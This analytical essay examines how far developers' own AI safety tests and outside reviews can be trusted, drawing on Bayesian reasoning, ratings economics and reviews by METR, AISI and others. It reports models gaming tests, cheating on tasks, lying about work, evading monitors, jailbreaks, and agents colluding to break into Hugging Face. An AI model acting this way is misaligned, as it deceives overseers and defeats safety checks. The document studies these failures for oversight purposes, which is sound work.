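Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 systems are unsafe, and that safe systems pass a test 95% of the time and unsafe ones 60% of the time. Then 855 safe systems and 60 unsafe ones pass, so the chance that a system is unsafe, given that it has passed, is 60 in 915, or 6.6%. A pass therefore lowers the risk only from 10% to 6.6%. A failure raises it to 47%, since 40 of the 85 systems that fail are unsafe. With these figures, a developer that reports a problem with its own model gives outsiders stronger evidence than one that reports a clean result.

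A pass multiplies the odds that a system is unsafe by the ratio of the two pass rates, 60% for unsafe systems to 95% for safe ones, or 0.63. If unsafe systems passed as often as safe ones, the ratio would be 1 and a pass would carry no information, however much work went into the test. Developers could estimate how often unsafe systems pass by running the test on a "positive control", a model known to have the dangerous ability. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report how often their tests detect them.

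Kaur also calculates how often an unsafe model would pass by luck. AdvBench, a widely used public test, contains 520 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. A model that answers 1% of such prompts harmfully would pass all 520 only 0.5% of the time. At a harm rate of 0.1%, it would pass 59% of the time, and at 0.01%, 95% of the time. A tester would need about 30,000 prompts to catch a model with a 0.01% harm rate 19 times out of 20. A clean result can therefore be strong evidence that a model lacks common failings, but almost no evidence that it lacks the rare catastrophic ones that safety frameworks exist to prevent.

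These figures are based on assumed harm rates, because developers have published few real ones, and on counting every prompt as an independent trial. Test writers often produce many variants of one prompt, and a model tends to respond to them similarly. If the prompts come in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, 520 prompts give only about as much information as 153 independent ones.

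Skilled attackers can do much better than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. Matching that with a fixed list would take about 4,400 prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign would instead break 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, even five failures in a row would lower the odds by less than eightfold. When a company advertises only how often its red team breaks unsafe models, readers can't tell which of these campaigns it ran.

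Passing tests is weaker evidence of safety if the system can recognise them. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) works through a simple case in which a misaligned AI misbehaves on a random 1% of tasks. If the odds that an AI is misaligned start at even, they fall below 1 in 20,000 after it passes about a thousand tests. But a misaligned AI that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would also pass all thousand, so the odds would stay near even. Anthropic's admission that its 5.2 models voice more suspicion of being tested therefore weakens its clean results, though nobody can yet say by how much.

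Reviewers who apply this reasoning to a real safety claim have trouble putting numbers on the evidence. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. For each piece of evidence, they asked whether it was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They found that the test results moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did poorly on those tests, and weakly supported the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use. They gave no figures because the probabilities were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

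### What a second checker adds

The same rule shows how much a second test adds. In each row of the table, 10% of systems entering the first test are unsafe, and safe systems pass each test 95% of the time.

| What the system has passed | Share still unsafe |
|---|---|
| One test that 60% of unsafe systems pass | 6.6% |
| That test, then an independent one of the same quality | 4.2% |
| That test, then one with identical errors | 6.6% |
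| That test, then an independent one that 20% of unsafe systems pass | 1.5% |

A second checker that makes the same errors as the first passes every system the first one passed, so its pass adds no evidence that a system is safe. Most pairs of checkers probably fall somewhere between identical and independent errors. If the second checker copied the first one's result half the time and judged independently the other half, 5.4% of the systems that passed both would be unsafe. Experimenters have measured how much errors overlap in people and in AI systems.

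The table also supports in-house testing. If only 20% of unsafe systems can pass a single strict test, 2.3% of the systems that pass it would be unsafe, compared with 4.2% for two independent tests of the weaker kind. If insiders know the system well enough to write the strict test, a pass from them is stronger evidence of safety than passes from two outsiders who can't. But outsiders have to know that the test is strict, and they usually learn this from the developer.

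Few AI rules require an independent checker. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions in countries such as Canada, Kenya and Singapore. Ninety provided for self-assessment, thirty allowed for an independent third party, and some offered a choice between the two. The third parties were involved at certification, not during development.

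### Choosing among examiners

A developer that can choose its examiner can weaken even a strict test. Suppose an unsafe system has a 20% chance of passing any one examiner, and its developer can try three whose errors are independent. The chance that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. If developers publish only a pass, 5.1% of the systems with a published pass will be unsafe, compared with 2.3% if each developer had one try. If outsiders knew that all three examiners had passed a system, the chance that it was unsafe would be 0.1%. The examiners' work is equally honest in each case, and the only difference is what the developer must disclose.

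A developer gains nothing by shopping among examiners who all make the same errors, since they would all give the same answer. Differences between examiners help the public only if the developer cannot hide unfavourable results. OpenAI and Google DeepMind control what their own documentation includes about outside tests, so a reader of a system card often cannot tell how many tests were run to produce a favourable finding.

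*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) makes a similar argument about credit ratings, the grades that agencies give to bonds and other investments. It assumes that every agency reports honestly, with some random error, and that the seller of an investment can look at several ratings and publish the best. The published ratings are then too high on average even though no agency is biased. If two ratings have independent, normally distributed errors, the higher one exceeds the truth by 0.56 standard deviations on average. With three ratings, the highest exceeds it by 0.85.

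In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, sellers of simple products have no reason to shop for ratings, because the agencies nearly agree and buyers pay more when they have more information. With complex products, the ratings vary more and shopping becomes profitable. Investors who haven't noticed the change keep trusting the ratings and pay too much. Assessors of frontier AI probably disagree more than raters of ordinary bonds because the methods are new, so AI is closer to the complex case. Skreta and Veldkamp also considered having investors pay for the ratings. That reduces the bias, but each investor would prefer to rely on ratings others have paid for, and the market for ratings could collapse.

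### Certifiers who depend on the maker

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, modeled a seller who knows a product's quality, buyers who do not, and a single self-interested certifier who can discover the quality and chooses in advance what to disclose. The certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimum standard. Buyers assume the worst of any product without a certificate, so even sellers of mediocre goods will pay a high fee for one. The certifier collects much of the value of the trade without lying, while telling buyers almost nothing. Competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

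Other work finds more benefit in certification. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, found that a certifier gives sellers a reason to make better products, although quality stays below what full information would produce. Harbaugh and Rasmusen, in *Coarse Grades*, argue that a simple pass mark can inform the public better than exact scores, because sellers of middling goods who would avoid an exact score will apply for a pass. Lizzeri's result fits today's AI industry poorly, since few customers refuse to buy an uncertified model. It would fit better if a law made certificates compulsory and one body issued them all.

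*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2012) models a certifier that can lie. An investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and only a bad one can default. A rating agency sets its fee and studies the investment, and its analysis is right with a known probability. It then proposes a rating to the seller, who pays only if the rating is published. Some investors understand this arrangement, and others take ratings at face value. If the agency gave a good rating to an investment it believed was bad and the investment defaults, investors ignore the agency from then on.

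The agency therefore compares the fee with the expected cost of getting caught. If its analysis is right 90% of the time and bad investments default 20% of the time, a lie has an 18% chance of exposure, and the agency will lie whenever the fee exceeds 18% of what its reputation is worth. It lies more readily when more investors are trusting, when defaults are rarer and when the client is more important to its business. There are few large AI developers, so each is likely to be an important client for any firm that makes its living testing models. Catastrophes are also much rarer than defaults. If the chance of visible failure is 1% instead of 20%, the chance of exposure falls to 0.9%, so a good reputation offers outsiders little protection. However, a developer has more to lose from a disaster than a rating agency has from a default, which makes lying less attractive.

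In this model, two agencies often serve the market worse than one, because the seller can publish whichever rating is better. Lizzeri reached the opposite conclusion about competition because his certifiers commit to a disclosure rule and his buyers draw the right inference from a missing certificate. Whether more AI evaluators would help therefore depends on whether developers can withhold results and how many readers would notice a missing result.

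Bolton and colleagues recommend combining three remedies. Clients should pay before they see the rating, which removes the agency's reason to flatter them. The law should require publication of every rating a client asks for, which stops clients from shopping for a favorable one. And because an agency paid in advance has less reason to do careful work, someone should oversee its methods. Economists have tested predictions like these on bond ratings, with much better data than anyone has on AI.

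### Supervisors who can sell their silence

A maker can also influence checkers inside its own organisation. Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, journal article 1986) models an agent who does the work, a supervisor who observes it, and a principal who owns the result and writes both contracts. The agent knows whether conditions are favourable, but the principal sees only the output. In favourable conditions, the agent can produce a modest amount with little effort and blame bad conditions. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of the true conditions, which the supervisor can hide but not forge. If the proof shows that conditions are favourable, the agent has a reason to pay the supervisor to hide it.

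The principal in Tirole's model can prevent the deal by paying the supervisor at least as much to report as the agent would offer for silence. Preventing the bribe therefore costs the principal money. The principal also weakens the agent's incentives, because an agent who gains less from the supervisor's silence will offer less for it. Tirole concluded that such coalitions may considerably reduce supervision and the flow of information within an organisation.

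The developer's product side can be treated as the agent, its safety staff or hired evaluators as the supervisor, and the public as the principal. The public writes neither the agent's contract nor the supervisor's, so it cannot outbid the developer. The developer could pay with a promotion or a contract to test the next AI model instead of cash. A board that set the safety staff's pay could act as the principal, as could a regulator that rewarded people for reporting. The theoretical model leaves out professional conscience, so it describes a temptation but can't be used to predict how often people give in to it.

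In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) extended Tirole's model to an agent who pays the supervisor to stop monitoring, so that there is no finding to suppress. They concluded that the principal can safely ignore this kind of deal if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. This conclusion may not apply to AI, because careful tests of dangerous abilities are expensive. The pressure on AI safety teams to narrow their scope, which Brundage and colleagues describe, resembles this kind of deal more than a falsified report.

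### Checking a gauge by its own readings

Philosophers have studied a version of self-certification in which nobody has anything to gain. Jonathan Vogel introduced the standard example in 2000, and *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett, 2013) describes it. Roxanne has no evidence that her car's fuel gauge works and no other way to check the tank. One day the gauge reads "full", so she believes the tank is full and concludes that the gauge was right. After ten days of this, she credits the gauge with a perfect record and infers that it is reliable. This reasoning is called bootstrapping, and almost everyone agrees that it is worthless. A gauge stuck on "full" would have earned the same perfect record, so the ten successes have a Bayes factor of 1 between a reliable gauge and a stuck one.

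It is harder to say which step is wrong. If Roxanne is justified in believing on the first day that the tank is full, she seems justified in believing that the gauge was right that day. After ten such readings, she seems justified in believing that the gauge made no errors, and therefore that it is reliable. Each inference looks sound, but the conclusion is absurd. Stewart Cohen raised the related "problem of easy knowledge" in 2002: if we can gain knowledge from a source before we know that it is reliable, we can use its own output to learn that it is reliable, which seems too easy.

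One answer is that Roxanne should never have trusted the gauge without some prior reason to think it reliable. But people also check their eyesight by looking and their memory by remembering, so such a strict rule would cast doubt on nearly everything they believe. William Alston had drawn a milder conclusion in 1986. He thought that someone whose senses were reliable could justifiably conclude this by using them, but that such an argument could not persuade a person who seriously doubted their reliability.

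Others keep the initial trust and try to block a later step in the reasoning. McBride's *The Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2017) offers a solution for those who think some sources can justify belief directly. James Van Cleve has argued that we may have to accept bootstrapping to avoid general scepticism, but Kallestrup, in *Bootstrap and rollback*, finds recent attempts to embrace bootstrapping inadequate.

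Barnett agrees, with qualifications, that Roxanne needed prior reason to trust the gauge. He argues that a doubtful source is no basis for believing anything, so using it to judge its own reliability is not a special mistake. For AI, this suggests that a developer's statement about its own safety could count as evidence if outsiders had separate grounds to trust its testing, such as results on positive controls that they had checked. The analogy is imperfect because a developer, unlike a fuel gauge, can profit from a favorable result, and may report less accurately on a launch than on matters where it has nothing at stake.

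Most in-house safety tests avoid bootstrapping because the developer's model can fail them and sometimes does, as OpenAI's "Critical" finding on hacking showed. Bootstrapping is a greater danger when a developer's only evidence that a safeguard works is that it has raised no alarm. Anthropic was in roughly that position when a setting turned off both its biological weapons filters on contractor platforms and the logging that would have revealed they were off.

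### Who decides what counts as failure

Applying Bayes' rule requires a definition of "unsafe", and a developer that writes its own standard decides which harms the definition covers. If no test covers a particular harm, systems that would cause it pass as often as systems that would not, so a pass is no evidence about that harm. More testing in the chosen categories cannot change this, and neither can an outside examiner who works from the developer's list. A critic could also argue that the company defines safety work within the same framework that produced the problem, because it names the dangers, presents itself as best able to manage them, and cites its success as a reason to be allowed to continue.

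Writing on AI safety already contains most parts of this argument, though usually with milder conclusions. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) observes that people often define the field, explicitly or implicitly, as dealing mainly with catastrophic harms from future systems. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, calls for attention to harms from policing, warfare and the algorithms that decide who qualifies for benefits, and for outsiders to help decide what a safety assessment covers.

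*Safetywashing* (2024) compared scores on AI safety tests with general ability across dozens of models and found that many of the safety scores correlated strongly with ability and with the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore build a more capable model and present the ordinary improvement as progress on safety. The tests may still be useful, since a model that reasons better may make fewer harmful mistakes. But such a model may also be better at helping someone build a weapon, and a score that mostly follows ability can hide that.

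Later researchers have examined whether tests resemble real use and whether the claims based on those tests are well defined. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and another public test with about 9,000 questions from real users and found them clearly different. The comparison covered ordinary use, so it doesn't show how closely the tests resemble real attacks.

Barrett and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's safety case never defined the "severe harm" it claimed to rule out. Elsewhere the company had written that society should decide whether a given harm is severe. The reviewers needed a definition to judge the argument, so they defined severe harm as a single incident causing more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They also pointed out that the three categories in the company's safety framework (misuse, automated AI research and misalignment)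 missed harms that arise from a combination of them, such as a person misusing a misaligned model.

The cure argument is right about harms that a developer leaves off its list, but it goes too far about the ones it includes. A severe test of whether a model helps with biological weapons is evidence about that risk, no matter who chose the category. Developers also choose some categories that don't suit them, as OpenAI's pause over its hacking threshold shows. The critic has a stronger example in harms that a company's ordinary business causes, such as lost jobs or surveillance by its customers, because a developer has more to lose by listing them.

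A defender of the developers can reply that someone has to write every standard. NIST, borrowing from an ISO/IEC vocabulary, treats a system as safe if it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions", and someone must define those conditions. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) proposes that legislation set the minimum, standards translate it into technical requirements, and independent certifiers check against those. Under this plan, several bodies would share the authorship. Even then, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out, model developers will have to identify which hazards are of concern. So no list of hazards will be neutral, but that doesn't justify leaving the list to developers, who profit from a short one. Outsiders can reasonably ask that people without a stake be able to see the list, argue for additions and force changes.

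Another reply is that outsiders may share the insiders' assumptions. *What Is AI Safety?* cites, among its examples of the emphasis on catastrophe, an influential paper whose authors came from a university, Google and OpenAI. An evaluator who trained among the same people may well leave out the same harms, and would then be like the checker with identical errors. This is a good reason to doubt that an outside employer is enough to make a checker independent, but it doesn't justify trusting the insiders' list.

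Barrett and colleagues tried to guard against shared assumptions in their own review. They recommend that reviewers work out the risks individually before discussing them or reading the developer's analysis. Their six-member team included specialists in safety engineering and machine learning, and many of the gaps they reported were missing steps that are standard in other high-risk industries. For example, there was no model of who would use the system and where.

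## Outside reviews of the same AI systems and safety claims

METR reviewed three of Anthropic's published safety arguments between October 2025 and May 2026. Each time it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but its criticism of the supporting argument grew sharper. Their judgments can be compared fairly directly because both assessed the same model using much of the same evidence. Other outsiders have tested models themselves or gone into a company to investigate what went wrong.

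### Anthropic's arguments and METR's reviews

The first review examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed a very low risk of "sabotage", meaning that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might hide a weakness in code or spoil the training data of a later model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the access that a small team received from 20 August. The team read the argument with and without its redactions, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and sample data from earlier tests. They could also question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel.

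METR asked Anthropic to confirm each item on a list of assumptions. One concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Monitors read this text for signs of bad intent, but a developer that rewards or penalises the text during training may teach the model to hide those signs. Anthropic first answered that it had applied negligible pressure of this kind. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing in METR's account suggests bad faith, but Anthropic seems not to have looked hard enough until METR asked.

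Other checks were more limited. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, to see whether their accounts matched. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the model. METR said it had to assume good faith on many claims, and that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

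METR's main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue misaligned aims "instinctively", without writing its reasoning down, and that Anthropic's tests would not necessarily reveal this. METR considered this unlikely, and not a serious danger given the model's limited ability. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists three and nine, largely because Anthropic changed its report in response. Anthropic said it largely agreed with the reviews, though not with every concern, and published without waiting to settle the remaining disagreements.

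In early 2026, METR examined a similar argument about a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But it said it was "uncertain" about one of the four main claims behind that conclusion, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

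METR expected Opus 4.6 to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial. METR also knew of mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and thought the assessment might have missed worse behaviour too. On METR's own software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although METR had not tested the two models in identical ways. On another set of long tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs.

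Private access both helped and hurt Anthropic's case. Anthropic told METR that its experiment testing whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than the published result implied. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments had undiscovered faults. Readers of the public report would have had no reason to draw either conclusion.

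Anthropic revised the report after seeing a draft of METR's review, and METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. For example, the report had originally treated reinforcement learning as the main way a model might acquire dangerous goals, and METR had pointed out that other stages of training could produce them too. METR also recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, from 10% of use to nearly all of it.

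The weakest evidence in the Opus 4.6 case was a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Anthropic surveyed staff because most of its tests of independent research ability had become so easy that they could no longer distinguish one strong model from another. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and surrounding software. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought so, but three had first answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and said that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

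METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticizes Anthropic's employee survey. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 45% and at 1% would have given the same answer. The survey's title named the threshold in question, and a heading referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see". Anthropic had followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it had read only summaries of the exchanges. It also doubted that staff can judge such things well, because its own earlier trials found that software developers misjudge how AI affects their work.

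METR also disputed Anthropic's argument, based on the survey, that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. It said AI could speed up progress dramatically well before full automation, for example by running and analysing every experiment while people only chose the direction.

METR finished two versions of this review on the same day, as it had done with the March one. In the original, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no": one of the five employees had never directly answered the question, so 15 people had rejected the idea, not 16. In the updated version, METR anticipates Anthropic's corrections, so it drops that objection and a smaller one about the omitted word "modest", and rates the presentation of the evidence as sufficient. Anthropic could correct the report's wording within weeks but could not fix a survey it had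 already run, and METR's verdict on the argument is the same in both versions.

METR wrote that if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was "very low". It agreed because of its own evaluations, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a scientific field. This supports Anthropic's conclusion but does not show that Anthropic had good grounds for it in February. Evidence from public use also cannot inform the initial decision to release a model. METR made a weaker admission in March, when it said it would have been less confident without several uneventful weeks of deployment.

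Time and scope also limited the reviews. METR reviewed the automated research section from 6 March to 27 April. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review does not cover. METR also had not reviewed the sections on chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic checked both of METR's 2026 reviews for material to redact, and METR disclosed that the company could also veto publication. The only resulting change came in March, when METR reworded a minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR could say publicly that it was conducting the reviews, so people could have noticed if one was never published. METR hopes to limit companies to redactions in future.

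### Tests of the models themselves

An outsider who tests a model directly depends less on how the company presents its case. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to defeat the safeguards meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single technique that got past the safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied for the test.

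OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. AISI could not verify that the final configuration worked because the version it received was misconfigured. OpenAI went ahead with the release after its Safety Advisory Group found that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk.

OpenAI also ran separate campaigns with outside red-teamers, and said that the final configuration blocked every serious jailbreak confirmed in them. This suggests that OpenAI had fixed the vulnerabilities it knew about, but it is much weaker evidence about how long skilled attackers would need to find a new one. A second attempt by UK AISI would have measured that. The institute already makes such comparisons. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of request.

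In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim objected that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, and that no company has to listen to its evaluators. He accepted that the repaired safeguards might be robust and that OpenAI's account monitoring gave some extra protection. His complaint seems fair, because the first attack took only six hours, so a working copy and a few more days would probably have been enough for a second attempt.

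Outside reviewers and OpenAI agreed more closely on what the model could do. GPT-5.5 scored highest on AISI's narrow hacking tasks, though its lead was within the margin of error. In one of ten attempts, it also completed a simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. The security company Irregular found that the model gave significant help to attackers of low or moderate skill. Experts at the US government's testing centre saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex when they tested it by hand.

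Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. But it found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophe from scheming, a model's covert pursuit of its own aims. OpenAI was willing to publish these results, including the unflattering ones, in its system card, though it summarized them itself.

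Rival developers can also check each other. On 27 August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's models. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, both companies relaxed some of the outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already public, so no release depended on the outcome.

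Anthropic and OpenAI each found strengths and weaknesses in the other's models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's reasoning model o3 better aligned than its own models. However, two general-purpose OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, put up little resistance to requests for help with terrorism and biological weapons. OpenAI found that Claude followed complex instructions well but was more vulnerable than OpenAI's models to certain jailbreaks. Outside testers can understate what a model can do when they use an unfamiliar setup, and Anthropic admitted that its setup might have disadvantaged OpenAI's models, especially on tasks with external tools.

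The exchange also showed that a result can depend on what the tester counts as failure. In OpenAI's tests of truthfulness, Claude declined to answer up to 70% of the time. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, answered more often and made up more facts. Claude's behaviour would suit a company that worries most about false statements, but might not suit one that cares more about usefulness.

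Both companies said the models they released after the tests had improved, but each was again judging its own product. Shortly after the tests, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access in a dispute over terms of use. Both said the dispute was unrelated to the evaluation. Even so, regular checks are unreliable if they depend on a rival that can withdraw access.

Gray Swan, a security start-up founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, tries to avoid this dependence by testing models and publishing the scores itself. Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December with 17 benchmarks, or standard tests. One measures reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives some of the results:

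| Model | Developer | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gray Swan says developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to zero because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Suppose an agent meets 20 such opportunities a day and its work resembles the test. At a rate of 4.1%, it would cheat at least once on 57% of days, and at 0.8%, on 15% of days.

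Gray Swan wants business from the AI developers it ranks. Its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers them findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". The company says that it pays for its public tests itself, controls what it publishes, and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. It developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, a chipmaker that also makes AI models. An Nvidia model still came last in Gray Swan's test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in documents and web pages, with attackers succeeding 94.3% of the time.

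A second outside test, CheatBench, run by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, ranked the models differently. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Claude Opus 5.5 was the least likely to cheat, at 11%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Any OpenAI model in that test must have scored 39% or worse, whereas four OpenAI models beat Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's test, so a developer could truthfully quote whichever ranking suited it. The two organisations may have tested different OpenAI models, and they certainly used different tasks. Both found high rates for Grok and for at least one Gemini model, which makes that result more trustworthy than the order at the top.

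### Investigations inside the companies

METR has also tried to judge several developers at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought, and non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with that company on which confidential details METR could disclose, and then wrote a public report on the industry.

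METR assessed whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly resistant to efforts to find it and shut it down. It expected this to become substantially easier for them in the following months.

Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 is the closest comparison, because it considered a lasting rogue deployment inside the company as one of eight routes to catastrophe. Anthropic judged that this route added little risk, and METR had agreed in March. METR's emphasis on the first step already being plausible is compatible with that judgment, since a small deployment that staff soon discover is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but it would leave readers less reassured.

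In a related exercise, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI model, to test one of the safeguards behind such judgements, the company's monitoring software. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) says that the researcher disabled or fooled the software with modest effort. If the monitors had also read the researcher's notes and planning, as they can read a model's reasoning, they would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR inferred that current models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did. The safeguard therefore depends heavily on models continuing to reason in text that monitors can read, which is why Anthropic's mistaken answer about training pressure in 2025 mattered.

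The four companies had no right to approve the Frontier Risk Report, a clear improvement on the terms of METR's reviews for Anthropic. They could still redact confidential material, and until a company approved the use of its information, it could withdraw without the public learning of it. METR openly says that it needs good relations with the companies, and that this influenced both the option to leave silently and its reluctance to contest redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

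In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the Hugging Face platform. While OpenAI was still investigating, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days in total on its premises examining the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of their review. METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the material. OpenAI chose the dates and questions in scope. It excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned repairs.

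OpenAI first reported that its agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR found that their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers, but wrongly believed that a checker would also examine how they had obtained them. METR also found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had been communicating on a message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

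If agents are trying to get answers, a developer can guard the answers better. Agents that organise to deceive a checker are harder to stop, and the same behaviour could defeat other kinds of oversight.

Six days was a short time to investigate an incident of this size. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and OpenAI supplied about 1,300 very long transcripts. The investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. On the third visit they learned that a term they had taken for a phase of a project was an agent's name, an error they would have published if they had left after two days.

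OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general terms of the work. It allowed METR to quote 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, whereas METR's private report had contained more than 100. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and METR made corrections and changes to emphasis and tone. METR acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction. It stood by its conclusions and praised OpenAI for being forthcoming.

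One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has in accident investigations, and a law requiring this for severe incidents if companies would not agree.

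### How often outsiders disagreed

| Outside check | Company's control over publication | Effect on the company's claim |
|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025 | Could review the text for confidential information | Conclusion confirmed, one factual answer corrected |
| METR, March 2026 | Could redact or veto | Conclusion confirmed, parts of the reasoning disputed |
| METR, May 2026 | Could redact or veto | Conclusion confirmed on other evidence, company's evidence inadequate |
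| UK AISI, GPT-5.5 | OpenAI summarised the result in its system card | Early safeguards defeated, final ones unverified |
| Anthropic and OpenAI exchange | Each published its own results | No release decision in question |
| METR, Frontier Risk Report | Could redact or leave silently, no veto | Broadly consistent with Anthropic's view of rogue deployment |
| METR, Hugging Face | Could redact | Account of the agents' motive revised |
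| Gray Swan | None over public tests | Scores only, with no verdict to confirm or overturn |

None of the outside reviewers covered here publicly overturned a developer's final judgment that a system was safe enough. METR confirmed three conclusions but qualified the reasoning behind each. AISI came closest to overturning a judgment, but it never got to test the safeguards that OpenAI released. Barrett and colleagues found that the conclusion of Google DeepMind's safety case was also stronger than its support.

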